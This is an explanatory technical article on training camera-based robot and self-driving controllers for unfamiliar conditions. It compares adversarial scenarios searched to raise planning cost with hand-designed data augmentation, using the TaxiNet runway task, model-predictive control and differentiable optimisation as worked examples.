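# Adversarial training scenarios optimised against planning cost, compared with hand-designed augmentation

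## How a robot gets from image to movement, and how it is trained for unfamiliar conditions

Adversarial training scenarios are scenes or traffic situations that make a particular robot or self-driving car move badly. Engineers find them by automated search and add them to that system's training data. The search selects scenarios that increase the planning cost, a score for how badly the planned or executed movement serves the task. This score might measure steering effort, how far the vehicle strays from its course, or how near it comes to a collision. In the older practice, hand-designed augmentation, a person writes the rules for producing extra training data, such as blurring the images or placing a stopped car on the road.

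A vehicle that steers by camera relies on a neural network trained on example images, and such networks often do worse in light, weather or traffic that the examples did not include. Both practices add training data to address this problem. Whether the extra data helps depends on how the vehicle turns images into movement, because an error early in that process may affect the movement a great deal or hardly at all.

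### From a camera image to a steering angle

Taxiing an aircraft along a runway is a convenient example because the only aim is to stay on the centre line. Boeing built an experimental system for this task, TaxiNet, under a programme of the US defence research agency DARPA. Research groups have used the task as a test case ever since, most recently in *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (2025). *Validation of Image-Based Neural Network Controllers through Adaptive Stress Testing* (2020) describes a version in which a simulated Cessna 208B taxis at 5 metres per second and a camera on its right wing takes one picture a second.

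The perception model, a neural network, turns each picture into two numbers. The cross-track error is the plane's distance from the centre line in metres, and the heading error is the angle between the plane's nose and the line. A controller then turns these estimates into a steering angle. *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models* (2021) gives a rule simple enough to follow by hand:

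$$\phi = -0.74\,p - 0.44\,\theta$$

Here p is the cross-track position, θ the heading error and φ the steering angle. Because of the minus signs, φ is negative when the plane is on the positive side of the line, so the nose turns back towards the line and p shrinks as the plane rolls forward. But the rule receives only the network's estimates. If the network always puts the plane one metre further to the negative side than it really is, the steering returns to zero when the *estimated* position is zero, and the plane settles parallel to the centre line and one metre from it.

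Many robots also have a planner in between, which decides where the robot should go next. *Synthesizing Adversarial Visual Scenarios for Model-Based Robotic Control* (Agarwal and Chinchali, 2022) presents a way to search for images that raise a controller's cost, and it describes the full chain. A perception network compresses the image into a short list of numbers. The planner combines that list with the most recent waypoints, which are positions or poses the controller should reach, and outputs the next ones. For a robot arm picking up a ball, the planner outputs five waypoints for the gripper to pass through. On the runway it outputs one, which consists of a distance from the centre line and a heading angle.

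### Model-predictive control

Agarwal and Chinchali's robot tracks its waypoints using model-predictive control, or MPC. The controller has a simple mathematical model of how the vehicle responds to steering and acceleration. It predicts where each possible sequence of commands would take the vehicle over the next few steps, and picks the sequence with the lowest total cost. Such a controller normally carries out only the first command or so, measures where the vehicle has ended up, and chooses a new sequence.

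The cost adds up two things, distance from the waypoints and effort:

$$J(w)=\min_{\zeta,\,u}\;\sum_{t=0}^{F}(w_t-\zeta_t)^{\top}Q\,(w_t-\zeta_t)\;+\;\sum_{t=0}^{F-1}u_t^{\top}R\,u_t$$

$$\text{subject to}\quad \zeta_{t+1}=A\zeta_t+Bu_t,\qquad u_{\min}\le u_t\le u_{\max},\qquad \zeta_{\min}\le \zeta_t\le \zeta_{\max}$$

In this formula, w is the series of waypoints and F is the number of steps the controller looks ahead. The state ζ contains the vehicle's position, speed and heading, and the command u contains its acceleration and steering. Q and R are tables of weights that an engineer chooses. In the simplest case, the first sum adds up the squared distance of each state quantity from its target, multiplied by its weight, so a two-metre error adds four times as much as a one-metre error. The second sum does the same for the commands. Large weights in Q make the plane correct its errors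 sharply, while large weights in R make it correct them gently.

The conditions underneath keep the answer physically possible. A and B contain the dynamics, or how the current state and command produce the next state, and the limits cap steering, acceleration and speed. With the usual choice of weights, the quadratic cost and linear conditions make the problem convex, so a solver will not get stuck in a solution that is only locally the best.

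The w in the formula is the planner's output, not the true centre line, so an MPC controller follows a wrong waypoint as closely as a right one. The same is true of simpler controllers, such as the one in *Quantifying Assurance in Learning-enabled Systems* (2020), which steers the taxiing aircraft using a standard formula based on the current error, its sum over time and its rate of change.

### Planners that learn the path from images

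Self-driving research has largely moved away from separately built stages. Guan, Liu and colleagues (2026) survey this shift in *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* and explain that when engineers tune each stage by its own measure, a better object detector need not produce a better plan. An end-to-end planner is a learned system trained to improve the final driving action or path. PilotNet (2016) mapped front-camera images directly to steering commands. Later systems such as UniAD (2023) keep internal stages for detecting objects and mapping the road, but train them to improve the plan. Most end-to-end planners now output waypoints or a whole trajectory, partly because engineers can check a trajectory against road edges and obstacles before a controller tracks it. They therefore still follow the outline of the taxi example, in which the system turns an image into waypoints and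 a controller follows them.

Most of these planners learn by imitating recorded human driving. Guan and colleagues describe the known weakness of this approach. Good drivers seldom leave their lane, so the recordings contain few examples of a car in the wrong place. After the planner makes a small error, the next image looks less like its training data, so the next plan is likely to be worse, and the errors compound.

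### Unseen conditions and how to test for them

*3D Adversarial Augmentations for Robust Out-of-Domain Predictions* (2023) counts any sample outside the training set as unseen data, even one of a familiar kind. An unseen condition, a whole type of situation missing from the training data, is harder to handle. For a perception model trained on pictures of a sunny runway, another sunny picture is unseen data, but a picture taken at night is an unseen condition. Agarwal and Chinchali tested a perception model on an unseen condition by training it on bright daytime runway images and then testing it on night ones, although the image generator used in their search had also been trained on night images.

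A change of scene can badly disrupt a working system, as a study of Boeing's TaxiNet shows. In *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System*, Fremont, Chiu and colleagues (2020) ran TaxiNet more than 4,000 times in a flight simulator, for 30 seconds each time, with random weather, time of day and starting position. The plane had to come within 1.5 metres of the centre line in the first ten seconds and stay there. It did so in 55.2% of runs and left the runway in 9.1%. Dim early-morning light caused failures, as did a crossing runway that interrupted the markings and the plane's own shadow, which moved into the frame on clear afternoons. When the team gave the controller true positions instead of the network's estimates, all the failing cases they re-ran passed, so the fault lay in perception. The paper does not list the original training images, which may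 have included some of these conditions.

Fremont and colleagues used a closed-loop test, in which the system's steering moved the plane and so changed the next image, and any mistake carried forward. An open-loop test requires fewer resources. The planner proposes a path at each moment of a recorded drive, and the test measures the distance between that path and the one the human driver took. Because the planner's choices don't affect what happens next, the test cannot measure accumulating errors or the ability to recover from them, as *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) points out. It can also give a worse score to a path that is just as safe as the recorded one.

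The two kinds of test can rank planners quite differently. In *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?*, Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) collected published open-loop position errors and Bench2Drive scores for seven planners. Bench2Drive is a closed-loop benchmark of 220 simulated routes. Its score multiplies the share of the route completed by a penalty for each offence, such as 0.60 for hitting another vehicle. UniAD had the smallest position error but the second-worst driving score. Across all seven planners, the rank correlation was −0.36, with a p-value of 0.43. A negative correlation is expected, since less error should go with better driving, but seven planners are too few to distinguish a correlation of that size from chance.

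Open-loop testing matches closed-loop results much better when it scores the right things. Wang and colleagues compared the closed-loop scores of eight planners with their results on NAVSIM, a benchmark that checks a planned path for collisions, road departures and progress, and found a rank correlation of 0.90. The choice of measure seems to matter more than the use of a recording. Closed-loop results also have a weakness, because nearly all of them come from simulators, whose images and traffic differ from real ones.

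### Extra training data made by rule

The simplest kind of hand-designed augmentation is image transformation, in which a program makes randomly altered copies of existing training pictures and keeps the original labels. Agarwal and Chinchali's comparison data for the runway is an example, though their main text lists changes of contrast, brightness and blur, while the appendix lists crops, rotations and shifts of hue. The discrepancy matters because cropping or rotating a picture, unlike blurring it, moves the runway's centre line within the frame, so the original label may no longer fit.

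Domain randomisation generates new scenes in the simulator. A person sets the ranges and the simulator picks values from them at random, in the hope that real conditions will fall somewhere among the variations. Fremont and colleagues used this method to retrain TaxiNet. They drew the time of day evenly between 6 am and 6 pm, made two-thirds of the scenes dry, and started the plane up to 8 metres off the centreline and up to 30 degrees off course. With a training set no larger than the original, the share of successful runs rose from 55% to 82%. The test runs came from the same ranges as the new training scenes, so this gain is little evidence of how the system would perform in conditions that nobody thought to include.

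Engineers can script dangerous road-traffic events by hand. In *Model-Aware Generation of Safety-Critical Scenes for Robust End-to-End Driving*, Seyam, Wiederer and colleagues (2026) built a set of these scripted hazards to compare with their own search. The scripts place stationary or oncoming vehicles on the car's route, and a separate planning program supplies the evasive path that the planner should learn. The script's writer chooses the dangers from general knowledge of traffic, without reference to the mistakes this particular planner makes.

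Recovery data addresses the compounding errors of imitation learning. The training examples displace the vehicle from its recorded path and include a path back. An early example is ChauffeurNet, a 2019 driving model trained with synthetic displacements. In Seyam and colleagues' version, a program shifts the car's path, then searches a large bank of human-driven trajectories for one that starts from a matching pose and can serve as the correction.

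### Adversarial examples

The idea of searching for difficult training data comes from image classification. In the mid-2010s, researchers found that they could make a classifier mislabel a picture by altering it too slightly for a person to notice. The fast gradient sign method, for instance, calculates how the classifier's error changes with each pixel, then shifts every pixel slightly in the direction that increases the error. Adversarial training adds such pictures, with their correct labels, to the training set.

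Volpi, Namkoong and colleagues (2018), in *Generalizing to Unseen Domains via Adversarial Data Augmentation*, adapted this defence against tiny alterations to prepare models for new conditions. Their procedure changes each image to raise the model's error, with a penalty for moving too far from the original. It measures that distance in the network's internal features rather than in pixels, which allows large visible changes as long as the content stays similar. The new images join the training set, the model trains again, and the cycle can repeat. After training on 10,000 handwritten digits from one collection, models recognised digits better in three very different collections but worse in a fourth that closely resembled the first. Volpi and colleagues attribute the worse result to training for the worst case, which neglects conditions close to the original data. They mainly compared their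 method with ordinary training and general techniques against overfitting, so we cannot tell from these results whether blur and brightness changes would have done as well.

All of this work searches for errors in labels. With a robot, a search can instead target the cost of the planned movement, and Agarwal and Chinchali argue that many image changes which disturb a vision model are harmless to control. They consider an engineer who can add a fixed number of training examples and wants the set that gives the lowest planning cost in test conditions not known in advance. Nobody can compute that set directly, because judging each candidate would mean retraining the network. A search against the planner and rules set by hand are both simpler substitutes, and the question is which should supply the examples when the amount of extra data is the same.

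## Planning cost and prediction error as search objectives

A search for training scenes needs a number to maximise, and the choice of number decides which scenes it finds. Four candidates matter here. Write s for a scene, y(s) for the true quantities in it, such as the vehicle's position, and ŷ(s) for the model's estimate of them. C(s, τ) is the cost of making movement τ in that scene, and τ̂(s) is the movement the planner actually produces. Then prediction error E (squared, for convenience), planning cost P and regret R are:

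$$E(s)=\lVert \hat y(s)-y(s)\rVert^2,\qquad P(s)=C(s,\hat\tau(s)),\qquad R(s)=C(s,\hat\tau(s))-\min_{\tau\ \text{feasible}}C(s,\tau)$$

Regret is the part of the cost that a better plan would have avoided. Collision risk, the fourth candidate, is a planning cost that counts only crashes. It can be the probability of a crash or, more often, a proxy such as the smallest gap between two vehicles. Seyam and colleagues use an objective of this kind. Its main term draws another car towards the planned path of the vehicle under test, and a timing term makes the two vehicles reach the meeting point at the same time.

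A scenario often scores high on one of these quantities and low on another. A planner that misjudges the position of a van parked two streets away makes a prediction error with no other consequence. A car that stops for no reason on an empty road has a low collision risk but a high cost under any measure that counts progress. If a lorry hits a car from behind at a red light, the car's collision risk is high, but its regret may be zero because no manoeuvre would have helped.

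### A runway example with two scene parameters

Suppose a search can alter a runway image in two ways. Each unit of parameter a shifts the perception model's estimate of the plane's position by 3 metres along the runway, and each unit of b shifts it by 1 metre across. Errors across the runway matter far more because they steer the plane off the centre line, so the planning cost is 10 times the squared error across the runway plus 0.1 times the squared error along it. The search must satisfy a² + b² ≤ 1 to keep the image close to the original.

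The two objectives are then:

$$E = 9a^2 + b^2, \qquad P = 0.9a^2 + 10b^2$$

Each is largest when the search spends its whole allowance on one parameter, but they favour different ones:

| Objective | Choice | Error in the estimate | Squared prediction error | Planning cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction error | a = 1, b = 0 | 3 m along the runway | 9 | 0.9 |
| Planning cost | a = 0, b = 1 | 1 m across the runway | 1 | 10 |

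If retraining on the chosen scene removed its error completely, the first choice would reduce cost by 0.9 units and the second by 10. The general argument for searching on cost is that an engineer who can add only a fixed number of examples should use them to correct the errors that do the most harm.

Whether the two searches give different results depends on the cost weights. In this example, the cost search chooses b only if the cross-track weight is more than nine times the along-track weight, and here it is a hundred times larger. With equal weights, both searches would choose a. The weights matter in the same way when there are more parameters. If a matrix S turns scene changes into errors and Q holds the cost weights, the error search follows the direction in which SᵀS is largest (its leading eigenvector), and the cost search follows the direction in which SᵀQS is largest. The two directions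 differ when the task is sensitive to some errors and the scene changes mostly produce others.

Li and Yang (2023), in *Transcendental Idealism of Planner*, make the same distinction for planners that choose between actions by their expected cost or benefit. They split any perception error into a planning-critical part, which changes how the planner compares two actions, and a planning-invariant part, which does not. In their example, a car two metres wide drives down the middle of a six-metre road, with a traffic cone between 2 and 3 metres left of the centre. Carrying on costs 10 if the car hits the cone and 0 if it doesn't, while braking hard costs 5 wherever the cone is. If perception places the cone 2 metres too far to the right, the cone appears to be in the car's path, so the expected cost of carrying on rises from 0 to 10 and the car brakes unnecessarily. Li and Yang calculate that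 only a third of this error, by squared size, is planning-critical.

With the same numbers, suppose perception places the cone 5 metres too far to the right, near the opposite edge of the road. The estimated cost of carrying on is still zero, so the car makes the right choice even though the error is two and a half times as large.

### Cost and regret

In the runway example, a correct estimate has zero cost in every scene, so cost and regret are equal. They also rank the images in the same order when a search changes only a scene's appearance, for instance by adding fog. The best movement stays the same, so regret subtracts the same amount from every candidate's cost.

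Searching for high cost and searching for high regret can favour different scenes when the search can make the task itself harder. Suppose that in one scene obstacles force every vehicle into a long detour, so the best plan costs 50 and the planner's costs 52. In another, the road is nearly clear, and the best plan costs 10 while the planner's costs 30. A cost search picks the first scene because the planner's cost is higher there. A regret search picks the second, where the planner's cost exceeds the best plan's by 20, compared with 2 in the first. Retraining can't save more than those amounts, so the planner has more room to improve in the second scene.

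Agarwal and Chinchali's objective is planning cost minus a penalty for straying from the original scene, so it does not make this distinction. When they applied it to the robot arm, the search crowded obstacles around the ball and made the ball smaller. The arm then had to make wider turns, and even a perfect planner would incur at least some of that extra cost.

Li and Yang give the example of a car that travels at 14 metres per second, brakes gently for comfort and needs about 30 metres to stop. It fails to detect a stationary vehicle ahead. If that vehicle is 20 or 25 metres away, the car would crash even with perfect detection. At 30 metres it could just stop, so the missed detection matters most there. Measures based on distance, or on how much the plan changes, give the worst score to the closest missed vehicle. Li and Yang's measure, the largest loss in the planner's preference for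 the right action over any alternative, gives the worst score to the 30-metre case. It is not identical to regret, but it also leaves out harm that correct perception could not have prevented. Seyam and colleagues screen out unavoidable crashes with a separate check, which discards the 15% of their generated attacks that leave the car no escape.

*Not All Errors Are Made Equal* (2024) compares these measures on scenes where a robot car interacts with other drivers. The scenes with the largest forecasting errors overlapped by only 35% with those selected by two versions of regret. A third measure, based only on the reward the robot obtained, marked every interaction as a failure. The paper suggests this happened because the forecasting model was trained on recorded traffic but tested with simulated drivers, which made the robot's expected rewards badly wrong everywhere. Regret is less affected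 by such a general shift because it compares plans within one scene.

The drawback of regret is that calculating it requires the best plan. For an aircraft on a runway, a solver can compute that plan from the true position. In traffic, researchers usually have to use a good reference plan instead. The reference can't cost less than the best plan, so the estimated regret is too low whenever the reference costs more. Work on environment design in reinforcement learning, which uses regret to choose training levels, relies on the same approximation.

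### Accuracy scores that ignore the plan

The research behind the cost objective began with a complaint about how engineers grade perception. Philion, Kar and Fidler (2020), in *Learning to Evaluate Perception Models Using Planner-Centric Metrics*, point out that a standard accuracy score treats a missed car far down the road much like one braking just ahead. They trained a neural planner on human driving from nuScenes, a collection of 1,000 twenty-second scenes from Boston and Singapore. For each moment of roughly the next four seconds, the planner outputs a map of probabilities for the car's position. Their measure, planning KL-divergence or PKL, compares the maps that result from the true objects o* with those from the detected objects o:

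$$\mathrm{PKL}=\sum_{\Delta} D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p(x_{t+\Delta}\mid o^{*})\,\|\,p(x_{t+\Delta}\mid o)\big)$$

D_KL measures how much one probability distribution differs from another, and is zero when they match. A phantom pedestrian on a distant pavement barely changes the maps, while a phantom car straight ahead changes them a lot.

To compare PKL with the official nuScenes detection score, Philion and colleagues deleted five vehicles at a time from the detected objects. The official score stayed about the same whichever vehicles they deleted, but PKL was worse when the missing vehicles were close or fast. They then chose 75 scenes in which the two measures ranked two sets of faulty detections differently, and asked online workers which set was more dangerous. The workers' answers matched PKL's ranking in 79% of 730 responses. Comments from some workers suggest that they had misunderstood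 the task, and all of them judged danger by eye, without evidence from actual crashes.

However, when Philion and colleagues added random noise to the positions, headings and sizes of objects, PKL and the official score got worse together. The choice of measure may therefore matter little for random mistakes. But a search selects extreme cases, and the runway example shows that the extremes of two related measures can be far apart.

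PKL also measures how much a plan changes, which is not quite the same as a cost. Li and Yang object that swinging widely around a cone that isn't there can have a low cost, while a slight shift in path can make the car hit a real one. They asked ten drivers to judge 258 pairs of scenes on which the measures disagreed. The drivers preferred Li and Yang's measure to the official detection score in 82% of cases, and to PKL in 61%. Over 15 passes through the training data, the official score of Li and Yang's object detector tended to keep rising, but neither planning measure improved much after the seventh pass.

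Forecasts of other drivers' movements raise the same problem. In *Rethinking Trajectory Forecasting Evaluation*, Ivanovic and Pavone (2021) simulated a vehicle heading towards another and compared two forecasts of the other's path. The forecasts were equally inaccurate, but one veered into the vehicle's way and the other veered clear. The planning cost was about four times as sensitive to the first (0.90 against 0.21). In a longer study the same year, *Injecting Planning-Awareness into Prediction and Detection Evaluation*, they found that distance from the vehicle is a poor guide to which road users matter to its plan, since the nearest are often pedestrians on the pavement. Reassuringly, they also found that one leading model's most likely forecasts were most accurate for the vehicles that influenced the plan most.

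Seyam and colleagues provide the most direct evidence, because they counted crashes. They ran DiffusionDrive, an end-to-end planner, through NeuroNCAP, a closed-loop test of collision scenarios with realistic images. In 95.9% of its crashes, the planner had detected the other vehicle. It missed the vehicle in 6.9% of all runs, and most of those (5.7% of all runs) ended without a crash. So a search for missed detections would have found many harmless scenes and few of the dangerous ones. But the criterion for detection was lenient (a detection rate of at least one half at distances of 5 to 35 metres), so some of these crashes may still involve errors in the planner's estimate of the vehicle's position or speed.

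### Position error and closed-loop driving

For an end-to-end planner, prediction error usually means the distance between its path and the one a human driver took. This distance again predicted driving performance poorly in *DriveE2E* (2025), which tests five planners in closed loop on situations reconstructed from real traffic. VAD had the smallest average position error, 0.89 metres, but UniAD drove best, with a success rate of 47%. The two measures were somewhat related, since the planner with the largest error also drove worst. By contrast, UniAD had a small error but drove poorly in the comparison by Wang and colleagues, so a planner's rank depends on the benchmark as well as the measure.

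Part of the reason is that recorded traffic can't react to the planner. Wang and colleagues give the example of a planner that cuts in front of another car, which looks safe in a recording because the other car keeps to its path. In closed loop, the other driver may have to brake or swerve. A collision-risk search that relies on recorded traffic can miss danger in the same way. The recorded path can also be a poor reference for measuring a planner's error. In Challenger, an open-loop test with hostile vehicles, the recorded path passes close to the attacker with no evasive move, so a planner that swerves away has a larger error.

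These comparisons rank different planners, but a search works on one planner at a time. Wang and colleagues cite a study by researchers at the self-driving company Waymo that is closer to that case. Within a single family of models, open-loop error and closed-loop failures fell together in a regular pattern as data and computing power grew, although the pattern did not hold across different designs. This result supports using prediction error more than the rankings do. But it describes averages over many scenes as a model improves, and a search has to choose between scenes for a fixed model. Two scenes with equal prediction error can still differ in planning cost, as Ivanovic and Pavone's forecasts did.

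### Objections to searching on cost

A hand-written cost function may leave out something that matters. Wang and colleagues describe a planner, SafeDrive, that scored best of eight planners on NAVSIM for avoiding collisions, staying on the road and keeping a safe time gap, but came only fifth in closed-loop driving on Bench2Drive. They think SafeDrive is overcautious. Bench2Drive multiplies a car's score by 0.70 when it drives too slowly, and NAVSIM has no equivalent penalty. If they are right, NAVSIM's score would do little to direct a search towards scenes in which SafeDrive drives too slowly.

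A cost can also cover too short a time. Wang and colleagues suggest that a planner that drives slightly too slowly might lose about 2% of its progress score in a four-second test, but on a full route it might miss a green light and eventually run out of time. The cost may also measure distance from the wrong reference, as the MPC formula does by using the planner's own waypoints. If the planner wrongly places them where the plane already is, the cost can be low even though the plane stays off the centre line. To catch this, a search needs to measure deviation from the true centre line.

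Using prediction error still means choosing weights, because setting both weights in the runway example to 1 turns the cost into the squared prediction error. Engineers can also learn the weights from human driving. Ivanovic and Pavone did this with 128 nuScenes scenes, for a cost with six terms, including distance from the lane centre, control effort and closeness to other road users. They then planned paths by minimising this cost on a separate set of scenes. The largest deviation from the human driver's path averaged about 0.6 to 0.7 metres in each direction. Learning the weights makes them less arbitrary, but people still chose the six terms, and the weights can't make up for a missing term.

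A search against one planner and one cost may also miss failures that a different controller would expose. Li and Yang accept that their results hold only for the planner they used. Their gently braking car needs 30 metres to stop, but one that brakes harder needs only about 20. Missing a vehicle at 25 metres therefore makes no difference to the first car, which could not stop in time anyway, but could cause an avoidable crash in the second. Seyam and colleagues found that training DiffusionDrive on scenes generated against it cut its collision rate by 18.3 percentage points, whereas scenes generated against another planner, SparseDrive, cut it by 6.7. Most of the benefit depended on generating scenes against the planner being trained. Engineers can repeat the search when the planner changes. In this case, the search took about 30 hours of GPU time for 50 scenes, plus 70 hours to render them,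 which is practical for a company with one planner but less so for a supplier whose perception model goes into many vehicles.

For such a supplier, prediction error has the advantage that computing it requires only a label, not a model of the controller, and the errors it finds are errors in any vehicle. Ivanovic and Pavone raise a related concern about PKL. When a score depends on one particular neural planner, a bad result may come from that planner, and many real vehicles use other kinds. They instead keep the prediction error but multiply it by the sensitivity of a general driving cost to each road user's position. The cost in the runway example doesn't depend on a controller either, because it needs only the two weights. A weighted error of this kind would be enough to steer the search from a to b. It would still miss failures that come from the planner itself, such as the crashes in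 which DiffusionDrive had detected the other vehicle but drove into it anyway.

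## Searching for hard images through a differentiable controller

Finding images that raise the planning cost requires working out how changes to an image affect that cost. A crude method is to alter the image, rerun the whole system and compare the results, but this is slow when the image can vary in hundreds of ways. Agarwal and Chinchali presented a faster method at the 2022 Conference on Robot Learning, in a paper that also circulated as *Task-Driven Data Augmentation for Vision-Based Robotic Control* (2022). They make every stage between image and cost differentiable, meaning that a program can calculate how much a tiny change in the stage's input changes its output. The search can then work backwards from the cost to the image.

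### From latent vector to cost

The search alters a latent vector rather than pixels. A variational autoencoder (VAE) consists of two neural networks trained together. The encoder compresses an image into a latent vector v, and the decoder generates an image from such a vector. Agarwal and Chinchali trained one VAE for each of their three tasks, then froze the decoder and used it as their renderer. The simplest task is a toy problem in which a robot finds its way around ellipses on a flat map. Its VAE represents a grey image of 10,000 pixels with 20 latent numbers. The robot arm and runway tasks each use 500 latent numbers. A runway image has 128 by 128 pixels in three colour channels, so the 500 numbers replace 49,152 values.

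The decoder helps keep the scenes plausible. It has learned to generate images like those in its training set, so the search can't easily produce the fine pixel noise of a classic adversarial example. For the same reason, the search is unlikely to produce kinds of weather missing from that set (the runway decoder was trained on night images, though the perception model was not). The VAE's latent numbers also have no assigned meanings, so one number may affect both the plane's position and the light. In a graphics simulator, an engineer could fix the position and let the search change only the light.

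The method works with any differentiable renderer. *Generating Transferable Adversarial Simulation Scenarios for Self-Driving via Neural Rendering* uses a renderer learned from photographs of a real place and inserts new objects into the scene. Some of the objects the search found still disrupted the driving system when the researchers recreated them in the real world.

At each step, the search runs the altered latent vector v̄ through the whole system:

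$$\bar v\;\xrightarrow{\text{decoder}}\;\bar s\;\xrightarrow{\text{perception and planner}}\;\hat w\;\xrightarrow{\text{MPC}}\;J$$

Here s̄ is the new image, ŵ the waypoints predicted from it and J the controller's cost. The chain rule then gives the effect of the latent vector on the cost:

$$\frac{\partial J}{\partial \bar v}=\frac{\partial J}{\partial \hat w}\cdot\frac{\partial \hat w}{\partial \bar s}\cdot\frac{\partial \bar s}{\partial \bar v}$$

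The second and third factors are derivatives of neural networks, which any deep-learning library can calculate. One backward pass gives the derivatives with respect to all 500 latent numbers, whereas estimating them by changing one number at a time would take 500 extra runs of the system. The first factor is harder to calculate because the controller's output is the solution to an optimisation problem and usually has no formula to differentiate.

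### Differentiating the answer to an optimisation problem

A problem with one variable shows how this is possible. Suppose the waypoint is w metres to the right of an aircraft, and the controller chooses a sideways movement u. The cost adds the squared distance that remains to the squared movement:

$$J(w)=\min_u\;(w-u)^2+u^2$$

At the best u, the slope of the cost with respect to u is zero:

$$-2(w-u)+2u=0$$

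This is the optimality condition. It has to hold for every w, so when w changes a little, u must change by just enough to keep it true. Differentiating the condition with respect to w gives

$$-2\left(1-\frac{du}{dw}\right)+2\,\frac{du}{dw}=0,\qquad\text{so}\qquad\frac{du}{dw}=\frac12$$

If the waypoint moves 10 centimetres, the aircraft's movement changes by 5 centimetres. In this example u = w/2, so we could have solved for u directly. A real controller has many states and commands and no such formula, but we can still easily write down its optimality conditions. Differentiating them gives a system of linear equations that a computer can solve.

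The search needs the slope of the cost with respect to w. Substituting u = w/2 gives J = w²/2, whose slope is w. Holding u fixed and differentiating only (w − u)² gives the same answer, 2(w − u) = w. The two agree because u is already at its best value, so a small change in u doesn't affect the cost to first order.

Agarwal and Chinchali used a software library called CVXPYlayers for this step. *Differentiable Convex Optimization Layers* (Agrawal, Amos and colleagues, 2019) describes how it works. The user writes a convex problem in something close to ordinary mathematical notation. The library translates it into a standard form, calls a solver and differentiates the optimality conditions at the solution, so it doesn't have to trace the solver's steps. In exchange, it restricts how the adjustable quantities may enter the problem and assumes a single best solution. The library is still in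 use, and *Solve and differentiate Convex Optimization problems on the GPU* (CVXPYlayers) describes version 1.0, which can run on graphics processors.

### Limits on steering and problems with no solution

Real controllers have limits. Suppose the aircraft can move at most 1 metre either way (−1 ≤ u ≤ 1). For a waypoint at 3 metres, the best unrestricted movement would be 1.5, so the controller outputs 1. A slightly different waypoint still gives 1, so du/dw is zero. When the waypoint is at exactly 2 metres, the best unrestricted movement equals the limit, and the derivative jumps from ½ to 0. At such points, Agrawal and colleagues substitute a least-squares solution of the linear equations, which they call a heuristic.

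Veviurko, Boehmer and de Weerdt (2023) prove in *You Shall Pass* that active constraints, the limits that the solution is pressed against, can make the gradient zero even when the solution is far from the best one. A small change in the problem can't move the solution across an active constraint, so the gradient is zero if every movement that would affect the true objective is blocked. Each further active constraint blocks another direction, and in the worst case no direction is left. The paper is about training prediction models, but a search for hard images uses the same derivative.

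Agarwal and Chinchali's cost largely avoids the problem, because it includes the predicted waypoint. In the example, J equals (w − 1)² + 1 for waypoints beyond 2 metres, so it keeps rising after the movement has reached its limit. A search that compared the movement with the *true* waypoint could still run into the problem. Suppose the true waypoint is 1 metre to the right and the perception model predicts 3. The aircraft moves 1 metre, at a cost of (1 − 1)² + 1² = 1. A prediction of 3.1 leads to the same movement and the same cost, so the gradient is zero. A prediction of −3 would send the aircraft 1 metre the wrong way, at a cost of (1 + 1)² + 1² = 5, but the search can't find it by following the gradient from 3.

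Veviurko and colleagues avoid zero gradients by replacing the set of allowed solutions with a smoother one near the current solution, so the solution can move in more directions. Starting the search from several points might also help.

Sometimes the limits contradict each other. If an obstacle requires the aircraft to move at least 2 metres but it can move only 1, the problem is infeasible, so there is no solution to differentiate and no cost. In a forum post, *How to catch exception for single elements of a minibatch*, a user reports that CVXPYlayers raises an error in this case, which can interrupt a whole batch of training examples.

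*Leveraging Augmented-Lagrangian Techniques for Differentiating over Infeasible Quadratic Programs in Machine Learning* (Bambade, Schramm and colleagues, 2024) offers a way to continue. Its software, QPLayer, shifts the constraints by the smallest total squared amount that makes the problem feasible, then solves the shifted problem. In the example, it would relax both limits by half a metre and return a movement of 1.5 metres. That provides a gradient, but the real aircraft can't move so far. A more common remedy, which CVXGEN's *Code Generation for Convex Optimization* recommends, is to replace a strict constraint with a penalty for breaking it. If only the obstacle constraint becomes a penalty, and the penalty is large, the aircraft moves the full metre it can and incurs a penalty for the metre it falls short.

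In the runway task, no image can make the problem infeasible, because the image affects only the waypoints, which appear in the cost, and the only constraints are limits on the commands. In the toy task, the controller must also stay on the correct side of a straight line drawn beside each obstacle. If the program redraws those lines when the search moves the obstacles, they may leave no feasible path.

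### The loss and the search procedure

The search minimises a loss with two terms:

$$L=-J(\bar v)+\kappa\,\lVert v-\bar v\rVert^2$$

The first term falls as the planning cost rises. The second, weighted by κ, penalises distance between the new latent vector v̄ and the original v. Agarwal and Chinchali write the same expression with the signs reversed and maximise it. They measure distance between latent vectors because two similar scenes can differ in most of their pixels, for example when the camera shifts slightly. They set κ to 30 in the toy task and to 100 in the other two.

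A small model that they call the adversary makes the changes. It is a matrix θ that multiplies the latent vector to produce a new one. For each training image, the procedure is as follows:

1. Fill a new matrix with random numbers.
2. Multiply the current latent vector by the matrix and decode the result into an image.
3. Run the original perception model and planner on the image, solve the control problem and record J.
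4. Adjust the matrix slightly in the direction that lowers L.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until there have been K rounds, and keep the scene with the highest J.

K is 10 in the toy task, 5 for the arm and 15 on the runway. After the search has gone through the training images, the perception model and planner are retrained once on the original and new images together. The controller never changes. The main computational load is solving the control problem so often. If the search covered all 44,000 afternoon training images from the runway, it solved that problem 660,000 times.

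Agarwal and Chinchali conclude from their experiments that a linear adversary is expressive enough. This is to be expected, because each image gets its own matrix, and a matrix can turn any nonzero latent vector into any other. On the runway, the search adjusts 250,000 matrix entries to change 500 latent numbers that it could have changed directly. Linearity would restrict the adversary only if one matrix had to serve every image.

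Two details of the published algorithm weaken the distance penalty. First, κ affects the path of the search, but the search keeps the scene with the highest cost J, however far it is from the original. Second, the random matrix changes the scene before the search has calculated any gradient. If the matrix's entries are small and average zero, the first new vector will bear little relation to the original, and the penalty has to pull it back. Separately, the first new scene replaces the original in the record whatever its J, so the search can return a scene with a lower J than the original.

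### How far the search moves

In the runway example with two scene parameters, the planning cost was 0.9a² + 10b², and the search had to keep a² + b² within 1. Agarwal and Chinchali's penalty would replace that fixed allowance, so the search would maximise

$$0.9a^2+10b^2-\kappa(a^2+b^2)=(0.9-\kappa)\,a^2+(10-\kappa)\,b^2$$

No value of κ gives a moderate change to the image. If κ is below 10, the coefficient of b² is positive, and the expression grows without limit as b increases. If κ is above 10, both coefficients are negative, and the best choice is a = b = 0, which leaves the image unchanged.

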